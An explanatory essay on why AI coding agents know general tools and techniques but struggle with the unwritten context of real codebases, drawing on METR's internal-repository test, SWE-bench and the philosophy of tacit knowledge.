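# Why AI coding agents know tools and techniques but struggle with the context of a real codebase

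## Working in an existing codebase: the task and the terms

An AI coding agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it read files, execute commands and edit code. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent works through it, often for many steps, without further help. Such agents are now in daily use. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that as of May 2026 its agent Claude Code had written more than 80% of the code entering the company's own codebase, according to Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*

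Most of the time, programmers change existing software that other people wrote. A project's files and the recorded history of changes to them make up its *repository*, or codebase. Somebody who wants a change writes an *issue*, a request to fix or add something. A programmer then edits the code and submits the edit as a *pull request*. A *maintainer*, who looks after the repository and knows it well, reads the pull request and decides whether to *merge* it, or accept it into the project.

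### One bug, from issue to merge

scikit-learn is a free machine-learning library written in Python, and its repository is public. A user filed an issue there under the title "Copy param ignored in TfidfVectorizer". `TfidfVectorizer` turns documents into numbers, giving a word more weight the oftener it occurs in a document and less weight the more documents contain it. One of its methods, `transform`, accepted a setting called `copy`, which by its name should decide whether the method works on a duplicate of the data or overwrites the original. The user had read the source and found that the method never consulted the setting. Some twenty lines further down, the code passed `copy=False` whatever the caller had chosen. The issue ended: "Is there anything I am missing?" OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints it, because the bug later became a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark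 that sets agents to resolve issues which people have already resolved.

To understand this complaint, a reader needs to know Python, a little about word weighting, and why a programmer might care about duplicating large tables in memory. All of this is *general technical knowledge*, which applies across projects and which textbooks, manuals and forum posts explain many times over.

Next the worker has to find the code. Here the user had already linked to the exact lines, which a worker can't count on. Scikit-learn's current guide for newcomers, *Contributing*, warns that telling the relevant code from the irrelevant is often the trickiest part. In linear regression, for example, the calculation itself may be a single call to an outside routine, below many lines that check the input. Any good programmer knows the search commands but still has to learn where this particular project puts things.

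Knowing Python isn't enough to decide whether the ignored setting is a bug or intentional. A newcomer who takes the issue's title literally will make `copy` work. The project instead *deprecated* the setting in pull request 14520, by Guillem G. Subies, keeping `copy` for the time being but warning that a later version would drop it. Scikit-learn's release notes, *Version 0.22*, give the change one line. Nothing in the issue's text pointed to that outcome, and the code contained a fixed `False` with no indication of why it was there. Under the current guide, contributors should wait to open a pull request until the discussion of an issue has settled on an explicit plan.

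The project's conventions govern the rest. scikit-learn keeps a deprecated feature for two releases and requires the warning to name the versions of deprecation and removal, so a setting deprecated in 0.22 would be removed in 0.24. The project also sets the category of warning. Python offers `DeprecationWarning`, which it hides from users by default, and `FutureWarning`, which it shows. Earlier versions of scikit-learn used `DeprecationWarning` with a custom filter that made it visible. That filter sometimes interfered with users' own filters, so the project switched to `FutureWarning` in version 0.22. Pull request 14520 predates the switch, and its test checks for `DeprecationWarning`, so a contributor who followed today's written rule would fail it. Anyone fluent in Python knows both warnings, but choosing the right one here requires knowing which convention the project used at the time.

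The contributor still has to decide whether to deprecate only this setting or also look through the library for others that do nothing. Under the guide, contributors should keep to the scope of the issue and leave unrelated lines alone. But the choice between a quick patch and a fuller repair often depends on what the maintainers plan to do with that part of the code, which the people who file issues seldom know.

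### What a test checks and what a reviewer checks

A change has to pass automated tests and human review before it is merged. An automated test is a short program that runs a piece of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A bug fix to scikit-learn should include a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. SWE-bench grades agents on the same principle. An agent gets the issue and the repository but does not see the tests. Its edit counts as a solution if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The second condition guards against edits that break something else.

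The test for the `copy` bug calls `transform` with `copy=True` and checks for a deprecation warning with one exact wording. People settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which an agent on the benchmark never sees, so OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible. Less extreme versions of this problem are common. When 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI, they flagged 38.3% because the issue left too much unspecified. That figure is probably too high, because an objection from any one of three annotators was enough to flag a task.

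A human reviewer looks at other things. At scikit-learn, two core developers must approve every pull request, and the guide describes their work as mainly reducing risk. Reviewers are expected to check whether the project wants the change, whether the names fit the rest of the library, whether the code is easy to read, and whether programs written against older versions will keep running. Tests can cover part of that last check, but most of the others require knowledge of the project. A patch that made `copy` work might well have passed every test then in the repository, and the maintainers could still have rejected it because they preferred to remove the setting.

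### Project context

The stranger lacks what METR, a research organisation that evaluates how far AI models can work on their own, calls context. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as information that experienced employees use for a task but that the task description omits and most outside experts don't have. In the paper's example, a maintainer fixing a bug remembers earlier bugs in the same package and guesses at the cause. She knows the code well enough to find the spot, and the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a patch and a proper repair. *Project context* is a safer name, since "context" has a second meaning for language models.

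Project context is defined by who has the information, whether or not anyone has written it down. scikit-learn's two-release rule is on a public web page, but it is still project context because a good Python programmer from outside the project would have no reason to know it. Pieces of project context differ in how a newcomer could learn them.

Some of it is *written* in the repository, like the two-release rule. Developers increasingly write such things down specifically for agents, in a *context file*. *Executable Code Knowledge* (2026) describes one simple format, AGENTS.md, which holds setup commands, coding conventions and other guidance. Context files can also hold the repository's layout, plans for particular tasks and general tactics, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad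 (2026) looked at 452 of the most popular public repositories on GitHub and found a context file in 48.67% of them. In the median file that named locations in its repository, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist, depending on how one interprets a reference. These missing locations suggest that written context goes stale, although Gholinejad concedes that they do not prove the instructions wrong.

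*Unwritten* knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done it. Gholinejad's examples are why a program stops retrying a failed request when it does, and which approach somebody once tried and rejected. In many teams, according to *Rasoi* (2026), a few people carry in their heads how the main parts of the system connect and how it got to its current form. The usual remedy is to talk to someone who knows. "I have to ask the developer why it was written this way," said one of the 20 agent builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed between February and May 2026.

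In the strict philosophical sense, *tacit* knowledge is knowledge that people use in skilled practice but cannot fully state. METR's maintainer, for example, may correctly guess from long experience that an error comes from the caching again, yet have no rule that would let a newcomer make the same guess. Software papers often use the term more loosely, for anything unrecorded. Lyu and colleagues do so, and *PRAXIS* (2026) counts workflow conventions and undocumented agreements between services as tacit. The looser usage obscures a practical difference. A developer can put knowledge that is merely unwritten into a context file in an afternoon, but can't do the same with judgement formed over years of dealing with bugs.

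### How an agent works

An agent is built around a model, a large network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The model learns Python by training on large amounts of public text and code, which may well include scikit-learn but normally not a company's private repository. The agent therefore has to get any information about that repository during the job.

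The way in is the *context window*, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A program called the *scaffold*, or harness, decides what goes into the window and gives the model its tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The scaffold puts together a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
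2. The model's reply is either a message to the user or a request to run a command.
3. If it is a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
4. The loop stops when the reply is a message and contains no further command.

To fix the `copy` bug, the agent might first search for that word in the file that the issue links to. In later rounds, it would read the surrounding lines, edit the code and run the tests. If a test failed, the error message would become part of the prompt and influence the next reply.

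A long job can take hundreds of rounds, and the prompt grows with each. Once the prompt passes a set length, Codex *compacts* it, replacing the record so far with a shorter one. Scaffolds vary in complexity. The basic one that Kwa and colleagues used had the model write one command at a time. Another had the model write six candidate commands at each step and score each twice, then ran the one with the best average score.

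*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a developer using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developer pasted in a bug report, and the agent searched the codebase, described the problem and edited the code. After another prompt, it added a test and ran it. Reviewing the edits, the developer noticed that the agent had wrongly changed one function call, rejected that change and moved on to the other five.

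A larger context window helps only with information that someone has recorded. Even if an entire repository fit in the window, an unrecorded decision that two people made over lunch would still be missing. An agent also does not build up experience from one task to the next, because the model's weights stay fixed. A maintainer who has fixed fifty bugs can draw on that work when fixing the next one, but an agent has only what a person or an earlier run saved in a file.

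Agents can sometimes ask for the context they lack. In Codex the closing message can be a question to the user, and some of the teams that Lyu and colleagues spoke to set up their agents to pause when knowledge is missing. The interviewee who described questioning the original developer was therefore overstating a little when he or she said the model "has no way to ask". But the user may not know the answer, and the model has to come up with the question first. *PRAXIS* describes a run in which an agent, with full confidence, submitted well-formed code that failed every test.

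Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a stronger model can work out more of a project from its code alone. But Gholinejad argues that no model can infer a decision that left no trace. The 2026 interviews are consistent with this, though they record what builders of agents report and do not measure how often missing knowledge causes failures. The puzzle comes from 2024 models and METR's small test on its own repository. In that test, contractors struggled with tools and methods that the agents knew, yet the agents failed at some jobs that an insider finishes in five minutes.

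## The original finding: METR's test on its own repository

METR ran the test as a side check on a larger study. Kwa and colleagues had measured agents on 170 self-contained software tasks that a program could score, and they wanted to know whether the results would hold for ordinary work. So they took five recent issues, all real work for METR's staff, from one of METR's internal repositories. They describe the issues as uncontaminated, meaning that they were not in the models' training data. The file names in one issue suggest that the repository holds the study's analysis code, which turns agents' results into statistics and plots.

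METR gave the issues to three models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and the second version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which METR labels "New". One issue described two unrelated pieces of work, so METR split it, making six tasks in total. Each model attempted each task at least five times. METR also recorded how long its maintainers took and, on four of the six tasks, how long a contractor took. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

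Maintainers then reviewed each submission as they would a colleague's pull request. A submission scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if they had quibbles but could still merge it, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework. The table gives each model's average score, with the number of runs in brackets.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time and score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | o1 |
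|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min, scored 1 | 0.35 (5) | 0.45 (5) | 0.875 (6) |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min, scored 0.25 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | no attempt | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min, scored 1 (slightly different version) | 0 (5) | 1 (5) | 0.85 (5) |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | no attempt | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min, scored 0.75 | 0.02 (12) | 0 (11) | 0 (8) |

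On four of the six tasks, no model ever produced a mergeable change. On the other two, results depended heavily on the model. Claude solved the second part of issue 9 in all five attempts, while GPT-4o never solved it. The averages don't show how many attempts were good enough to merge, but they allow a partial estimate. On issue 1, o1 averaged 0.875 over six runs, so at least five of those runs must have scored 0.75 or more.

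METR also tried having contractors do the scoring. Maintainers' scores for the same work correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, and contractors' scores at only 0.5 to 0.6. Contractors also took 8 minutes per submission, compared with 3.5 for maintainers. Outsiders apparently find it hard even to recognise a good change to this repository. Even a maintainer's 3.5-minute review would offset much of the time an agent could save on a five-minute job, although METR notes that easy issues were generally quicker to review.

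### Three of the issues

Issue 1 consists of half a sentence and an error message. One step of the analysis had crashed because the program tried to save a picture in a folder that did not exist, and the obvious fix is to make the program create the folder first. The message includes the name of the step, the full command and the missing path, so even someone who has never seen the repository has most of what they need to fix the problem. Kwa and colleagues say that models were consistently able to add a missing folder-creation step to one stage of a data pipeline. That description matches issue 1, but only o1's score on the issue supports the word "consistently".

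Issue 8, "Reweighting in bootstrapping", contains a single sentence saying that the hierarchical bootstrapping currently does not reweight runs. *Bootstrapping* estimates how uncertain a result is by drawing many random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, recalculating the result for each sample and measuring the spread. METR's version is hierarchical because it draws families of similar tasks first, then tasks within them, then runs. METR also gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, which stops large families from dominating. A random sample has a different make-up from the original data, so presumably the weights should change with it. The issue does not specify which weights it means or where in the calculation they belong, so even an expert in bootstrapping would have to work that out from the code. A maintainer needed 20 minutes. The contractor took 113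 minutes and submitted work that still needed changes, and all 15 runs by the models scored zero.

Issue 11 required simple comments across ten Python files. Comments are notes to human readers that Python ignores, so the job involves no difficult programming. Kwa and colleagues call it the simplest issue for the maintainers, who took less than five minutes. A contractor took 93 minutes and produced a mergeable result, but the models never did. Kwa and colleagues report 30 unsuccessful runs, though the runs in their table add up to 31.

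METR contrasts people and models in a paragraph headed "Qualitative impressions". Contractors often did not know the tools and techniques in the codebase, and asked things like "what is DVC?" or "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC (Data Version Control) is a program that tracks the steps in a data analysis and reruns the ones that need it. The models consistently showed that they knew such tools and techniques, but METR writes that they "appear to struggle with the larger context required for working in a real codebase".

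### How much slower the contractors were

The contractors took between 5.5 and 18.6 times as long as the maintainers, which Kwa and colleagues report as 5 to 18 times. The differences in minutes vary less. On issues 1, 8, 9 and 11, the contractors needed 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes more than the maintainers, a similar amount whether the job takes a maintainer five minutes or twenty. This looks more like time spent up front learning an unfamiliar project than like general slowness. Four attempts can only hint at this, though, and on issue 8 the contractor stopped short of a mergeable solution, so the true gap there is larger.

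METR found something similar on SWE-bench Verified, the part of the benchmark that passed OpenAI's screening. Annotators had sorted the fixes into four ranges by how long they estimated each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR gave contractors four fixes from the shortest range, under 15 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of these times, which keeps one slow attempt from dominating, is 32.9 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 3.9 minutes for the range.

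That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because METR calculated 3.9 minutes as the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, and nobody estimated it for these particular fixes. But three of the four attempts took longer than the 15-minute limit, and two took more than four times that long. On two fixes from the one-to-four-hour range, contractors took between two and three hours, about what the annotators expected. Extra time at the start of each job would produce this pattern, since an additional half hour or hour matters much more on a ten-minute job than on a three-hour one.

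Missing project context explains only part of the extra time. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 contractor attempts at the main study's tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of general technical knowledge, such as how to forward a network port. The person who asked what bootstrapping was also lacked general knowledge of this kind. The 5 to 18-fold difference therefore reflects missing context, rusty technical knowledge and unfamiliarity with the test, and Kwa and colleagues have no figures that separate these causes.

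### Which human's time predicts the agent's success

How long a task "takes" matters to METR because its main measure depends on it. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. To find it, METR has skilled people do a large set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks several times each, and fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

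Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the agent's time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so p = σ(0) = 1/2.

METR calculates t as the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts, ignoring failures. David Rein, a co-author of the study, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that a person may fail only because METR misjudged their expertise, for example if they have never used a tool the task depends on. A success is firmer evidence because it shows that somebody can do the task in that time. Rein adds that METR wants to factor expertise out of the measure. Models can already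 answer questions that very few people can, yet they struggle with simple tasks that need no rare knowledge.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake in choosing between maintainers' and contractors' times. Suppose that β is 1 and the logarithms are natural ones. Then e^(−(log h − log t)) is simply t/h, and the formula becomes

p = 1/(1 + t/h) = h/(h + t)

With a slope of 1, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so this slope is slightly too steep but close.

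The 50% horizon of o1 was about 39 minutes. Based on the maintainer's time of five minutes, o1 should have an 89% chance (39/44) of solving issue 11. Based on the contractor's 93 minutes, it should have a 30% chance (39/132). It failed all eight times. If the runs were independent, the probability of eight failures would be about three in 100 million on the maintainer's time and about 6% on the contractor's. A gentler slope, with the 80% horizon six times shorter than the 50% horizon, changes the two predictions to 83% and 34%, but eight failures are still far more likely on the contractor's time.

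Agents resemble contractors in their lack of context. Kwa and colleagues conclude that time horizons may correspond better to the work of someone with little context than to an insider's. METR now tells readers of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates, to picture a new hire or a freelance contractor when they see a two-hour task.

However, runs on the same task are not independent, which weakens the evidence a lot. METR tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. So the 30% for o1 is an average over many tasks of similar length, and its chance on any one of them may be close to zero or close to one. In the extreme case where o1 either always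 solves a task or always fails it, eight failures on issue 11 give no more information than one. Those failures are then 11% likely based on the maintainer's time and 70% likely based on the contractor's. This favours the contractor's time by about six to one, compared with two million to one when the runs are treated as independent.

The formula is also doubtful for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. The maintainers' times for five of METR's six tasks fall in that range. If a five-minute job is about as hard for o1 as a 30-minute one, o1's predicted success on issue 11 should be nearer 57% than 89%, which makes its failures less surprising.

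The tasks that o1 solved fit the maintainers' times better. On issue 1, the contractor's 81 minutes imply a success rate of about a third, but o1 produced a mergeable fix in at least five runs out of six. The second part of issue 9 had a similar result. Four of the six tasks have times for both a maintainer and a contractor. Averaged over those four, the formula gives o1 a success rate of 83% by the maintainers' times and 31% by the contractors'. The published averages put the actual rate between 41% and 50%, which is closer to the contractors' figure but well above it. Kwa and colleagues call the models' results "reasonably consistent" with contractor times in one place and "not inconsistent" with them in another, and the weaker wording fits these numbers better.

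Even a close match would not show that agents and contractors fail for the same reason. METR says the contractors lost time on tools the models had already learned.

### How firm the finding is

Much of the argument depends on issue 11, but Kwa and colleagues don't print its text, as they do for issues 1 and 8, or describe what the agents submitted. In *AI Can Solve Your Benchmark. Can It Fix Your Codebase?*, Russo (2026), a professor of software engineering, attributes the failures to conventions the issue didn't explain, such as which files needed comments, how the project writes them and how much detail its readers want. That is plausible, given how much scikit-learn contributors need to know about the project's conventions, but readers can't confirm it without the issue's text.

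The job was also repetitive, though the scores count against repetition as the explanation for the failures. Even with all the context it needed, an agent that got each file right three times out of four would get all ten right in only about 6% of runs. But a nearly complete set of comments should have earned 0.25, and GPT-4o's average of 0.02 over 12 runs works out to a single run with that score. Every other run by any model got 0.

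Giving up early would explain the zeros better. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by o1 on the main study's tasks, and in half of them the agent abandoned the task partway or submitted its answer without checking it. An agent that comments on three files and then submits lacks persistence, whatever it knows about the project. It may also fail to look things up, as METR saw on other tasks.

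METR did not quiz the models or the contractors on what they knew, and the impression of the contractors comes from four timed attempts. Gaps in a person's knowledge are also easier to spot, because a contractor who has never heard of DVC will ask about it or search for it, while a model with the same gap may write a plausible command and carry on. The models almost certainly knew the common tools, but this evidence doesn't show how large their advantage over the contractors was.

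The agents might have done better with better scaffolds. GPT-4o and Claude used METR's basic scaffold, which had only very simple ways to keep the prompt within the context window. Only o1 used the scaffold that chooses among six candidate commands. Kwa and colleagues put limited effort into getting the models to perform their best and treat their results as a reasonable lower bound.

The test does support the narrower conclusion that all three models failed every time on some jobs insiders found trivial, and that the insiders' working time was a poor guide to which jobs these would be. Issue 1, the second part of issue 9 and issue 11 each took a maintainer five minutes, but o1 nearly always succeeded on the first two and always failed on issue 11. Missing context may well explain the difference, especially on issue 8, where the text leaves so much out, but METR did not test this by giving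 the agents the missing information and running them again.

### Newer models

Time horizons have grown far beyond o1's 39 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

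With a 40-hour horizon, the simple formula predicts 96% success on a 93-minute task and 99.8% on a five-minute task. If the formula still holds, a current model should solve issue 11 nearly every time, whichever person's time is used as the task length. METR's small test would then no longer show whether agents resemble insiders or outsiders. Testing that would require issues that take a contractor days.

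Organisations that try current models on their own work still find that they fall short. The November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, which is METR's own work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons at 80% success are 33 times shorter on OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times shorter on Google's, than estimates based on benchmarks. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of project context. For example, a model could know everything about METR's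 past evaluations and still lack the judgement to design a good one.

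## Why models might know tools better than projects

Models learn about DVC from text such as its public manual, tutorials and forum discussions. Textbooks have explained bootstrapping for decades. But hardly anyone outside METR has had reason to write about METR's internal repository. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the text it is given, so the model learns well what many documents repeat, but training can't teach it a convention that appears in none of them. On this account, the contrast METR noticed comes from a difference in the amount of text.

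A contractor with five years' experience knows the tools she has used at work and may never have come across DVC, while a model has been trained on text about nearly every tool that people discuss in public. Both start out knowing nothing about a private project.

Much code falls somewhere between a famous tool and a private project. Brodsky's *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?* describes a study led by Alex Gu of MIT, in which models did best on tasks that closely resembled their training examples and worse with specialised libraries and little-used languages, which are rarer in the training data. According to the study, the same applies to internal tools, though Brodsky gives no figures. scikit-learn should be one of the easier cases, since models have probably seen its guide. But they may also have seen versions from before the project changed its deprecation warnings,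 so an agent still has to check which rule applies.

A model's strong general knowledge may also cause mistakes. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), the sociologist Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne describe a failure called overshadowing, in which an answer can be so well established in writing that a model gives it even when a small change to the question has made it wrong. By the same logic, a project that does something common in an uncommon way would be harder for a model than one with no common counterpart.

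Unless a company trains a model further on its own code, facts about a private project can reach the model only through the context window, during the job. This explains why an agent starts without knowledge of the project, but not why it would still fail with access to the whole repository. Philosophers and programmers were debating what a person can learn from reading long before AI agents existed.

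### Ryle and Polanyi on skill

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The pupil can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another rule about when to use the rules wouldn't help, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end. "We can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods," Ryle concluded. He meant that people learn methods by practising under correction until they can judge their own mistakes.

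An agent that has read a project's entire guide could be in the pupil's position, with what Ryle called "museum-possession" of the project's rules rather than "workshop-possession". But his distinction doesn't match METR's. Writing good Python is a skill, and Ryle judges skill by performance, so a model that writes good Python has that skill. scikit-learn's two-release rule is a fact that an agent may never have seen. Ryle gives a reason why knowing facts about a project might not lead to good work on it, but he doesn't explain why an agent lacks those facts.

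The main objection is that skill may be a kind of factual knowledge. *Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson, 2001) defends this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a simple version, in which knowing how to swim means knowing of a particular way that it is a way to swim. Ryle's endless chain of rules arises only if people must consider a fact before acting on it, and the philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that they needn't. Someone leaving a room turns the knob because she knows that this opens the door, without stopping to think about it.

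The view that skill is factual knowledge has trouble with a learner who watches a swimmer, believes an instructor who tells her that this is a way she could swim too, and would still drown. Defenders answer that she has to know the fact in a practical form. Critics find this obscure, or suspect that the practical form is just skill under another name. One defender, Pavese, compares it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out. If that is right, the way a document states the facts matters, and it would help an agent most when it broke a task into steps the agent could already carry out. "Run this command, then update that file" should work better than "keep the interface consistent".

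Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, doubted that people could write down everything they know. His best-known statement of the idea, in *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives recognising a face as one example. Almost any description of a friend fits millions of strangers, yet people recognise the friend at a glance. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Similarly, medical students learn symptoms from textbooks but can't use them until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi's explanation was that people rely on many details while attending to the whole, and often can't say what those details are. Instructions therefore leave a gap that pupils have to fill by their own effort.

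An agent could likewise read everything METR's maintainer was able to write down about a package and still lack her ability to spot the likely cause of a bug.

But machines can learn things that nobody has stated. In the 1980s and 1990s, the builders of "expert systems" interviewed specialists and turned their answers into code, so anything the specialists couldn't put into words was lost. Today's models are neural networks, which don't depend on such interviews. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes how neural networks adjust their weights over many attempts and can learn to recognize badly written digits without anyone supplying a rule. A model could pick up an unstated sense of good Python in the same way.

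But this kind of learning happens in training and takes a great many examples. One repository holds few examples of its maintainers' judgement, and the agent's weights don't change while it works there. The objection is therefore much stronger for general skill than for skill at a particular project, which is roughly the division METR saw.

### Collins on what insiders don't say

Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it needs to be. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he divides it into three kinds. Relational knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge comes from taking part in the life of a group. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to the book's reviewers, he adds that relational knowledge goes unsaid "for no deep reason". People may be keeping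 a secret, or an insider may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". He expects that science could in principle spell out somatic knowledge too, but he can't foresee how anyone would do this for collective knowledge.

Collins and Thorne return to the subject of Collins's first published paper, physicists trying to build a new type of laser. A builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally put one heavy component, about the size of a car battery, on the bench. The wire to the upper electrode was then too long, and the laser failed because the wire had too much inductance, which resists rapid changes in current. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the component upside down just above the electrode. Their lasers had a chance of working even if they had never thought about inductance, which physicists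 only later used to explain the difference.

Most unwritten knowledge about a repository is relational in this sense, including the undocumented agreements that *PRAXIS* counts as tacit. Somatic knowledge hardly matters to an agent that edits text. Collective knowledge may matter a lot, because maintainers have to judge what is good enough for their project. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short of perfect.

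An agent that can read everything would still miss anything insiders say but don't write down. Collins and Thorne argue that this matters most for new knowledge, which experts discuss long before they publish it. They describe gravitational-wave physicists who decided not to follow up a paper that challenged their methods. One physicist praised its text, equations and figures, but the group had never heard of the author or the journal, and the argument was of a type their field no longer took seriously. Someone with only the paper would have had little reason to dismiss it.

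Software developers write down more of their discussions than physicists do. In a public project, much of the debate takes place in issues and pull requests, where an agent can read it. An agent should therefore struggle more at a company whose team makes its decisions in meetings.

One reviewer of *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* read its categories differently from Collins. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) disputes his definition of tacit knowledge, objecting that he blurs the line between a process and somebody's knowledge of it. A physicist's account of why a bicycle stays upright, for instance, needn't be what the cyclist knows. A more practical objection for agents is that the barrier seems to be access. Collins and Thorne concede that a model could join a community of experts and learn from its conversation, although they think it would first need a broader, structured education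 in the field. A team that records its meetings has already removed part of the barrier.

Collins and Thorne also make the bolder claim that models seem to get cleverer because people have written down more of the answers, not because the models reason better. That may be true of well-known puzzles, but it is hard to believe of programming jobs that take a person a week, which current models can finish even though such jobs seldom have a published answer.

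### Naur on the theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur applied Ryle's idea to software in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that programmers' main product is their own understanding of the program, which he called its theory. A programmer who has the theory can explain which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why the code is the way it is. She can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, which tells her where a change belongs. Naur thought nobody could reduce this sense of similarity to rules, just as nobody could write rules for which faces or tunes are alike.

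His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written one that worked well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and got the full code, the documentation, written design discussions and personal advice from group A. When group B proposed ways to add the new features, group A instantly saw that several major proposals ignored facilities already built into the compiler and instead added patches that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. Group A suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without such advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless.

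Naur concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". New programmers have to work closely with people who already have the theory. Once nobody has it, Naur considered the program dead, even if it still runs. He advised a new team to write a fresh one. An agent with access to every file but no contact with the maintainers would be worse off than group B.

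The compiler story doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Naur says the documentation discussed the neglected facilities "at length", so Group B could have read about them. The group either overlooked them or didn't see that they applied. Failing to use written knowledge doesn't prove that the knowledge was impossible to write. Naur softens the claim a few lines later, saying that reviving a program is at best costly and may produce a different theory from the original. A different theory could still be good enough to fix a bug.

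Two software researchers, Barn and Clark, reject a premise of the argument. They hold that one program may have several theories and that people must be able to state each one separately from the program. If they are right, someone could write out a theory for an agent.

Naur's essay found new readers after a METR trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools. In *AI slows down open source developers. Peter Naur can teach us why*, Whiles suggests that the developers had rich mental models of their projects but could pass only fragments on to the AI. In *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, Dave (2025) argues that language models can't have theories at all, because people build a theory by doing the work and models only take in the finished output.

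That is a fair description of how a model first learns from text, but not of how an agent works. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke points to agents' logs, which are full of guesses about how a system works, attempts to confirm or refute them, and revised guesses. When he looks for the cause of a bug, he often races one or more agents, and sometimes they find it first. He doesn't believe anyone can debug a million-line codebase without building a theory of it. He allows that agents may build only local theories, good enough for one change, and may struggle with truly unusual programs.

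Goedecke's experience partly supports both sides. He rejects about 80% of his agents' output at a glance because it doesn't fit his understanding of the system, and only about 10% ends up in his pull requests. These are one developer's estimates, but they suggest that even when agents clearly have theories, those theories are often wrong or too narrow. He had models as recent as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in mind, so the problem persisted in newer models than those METR tested in its repository.

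### Five explanations

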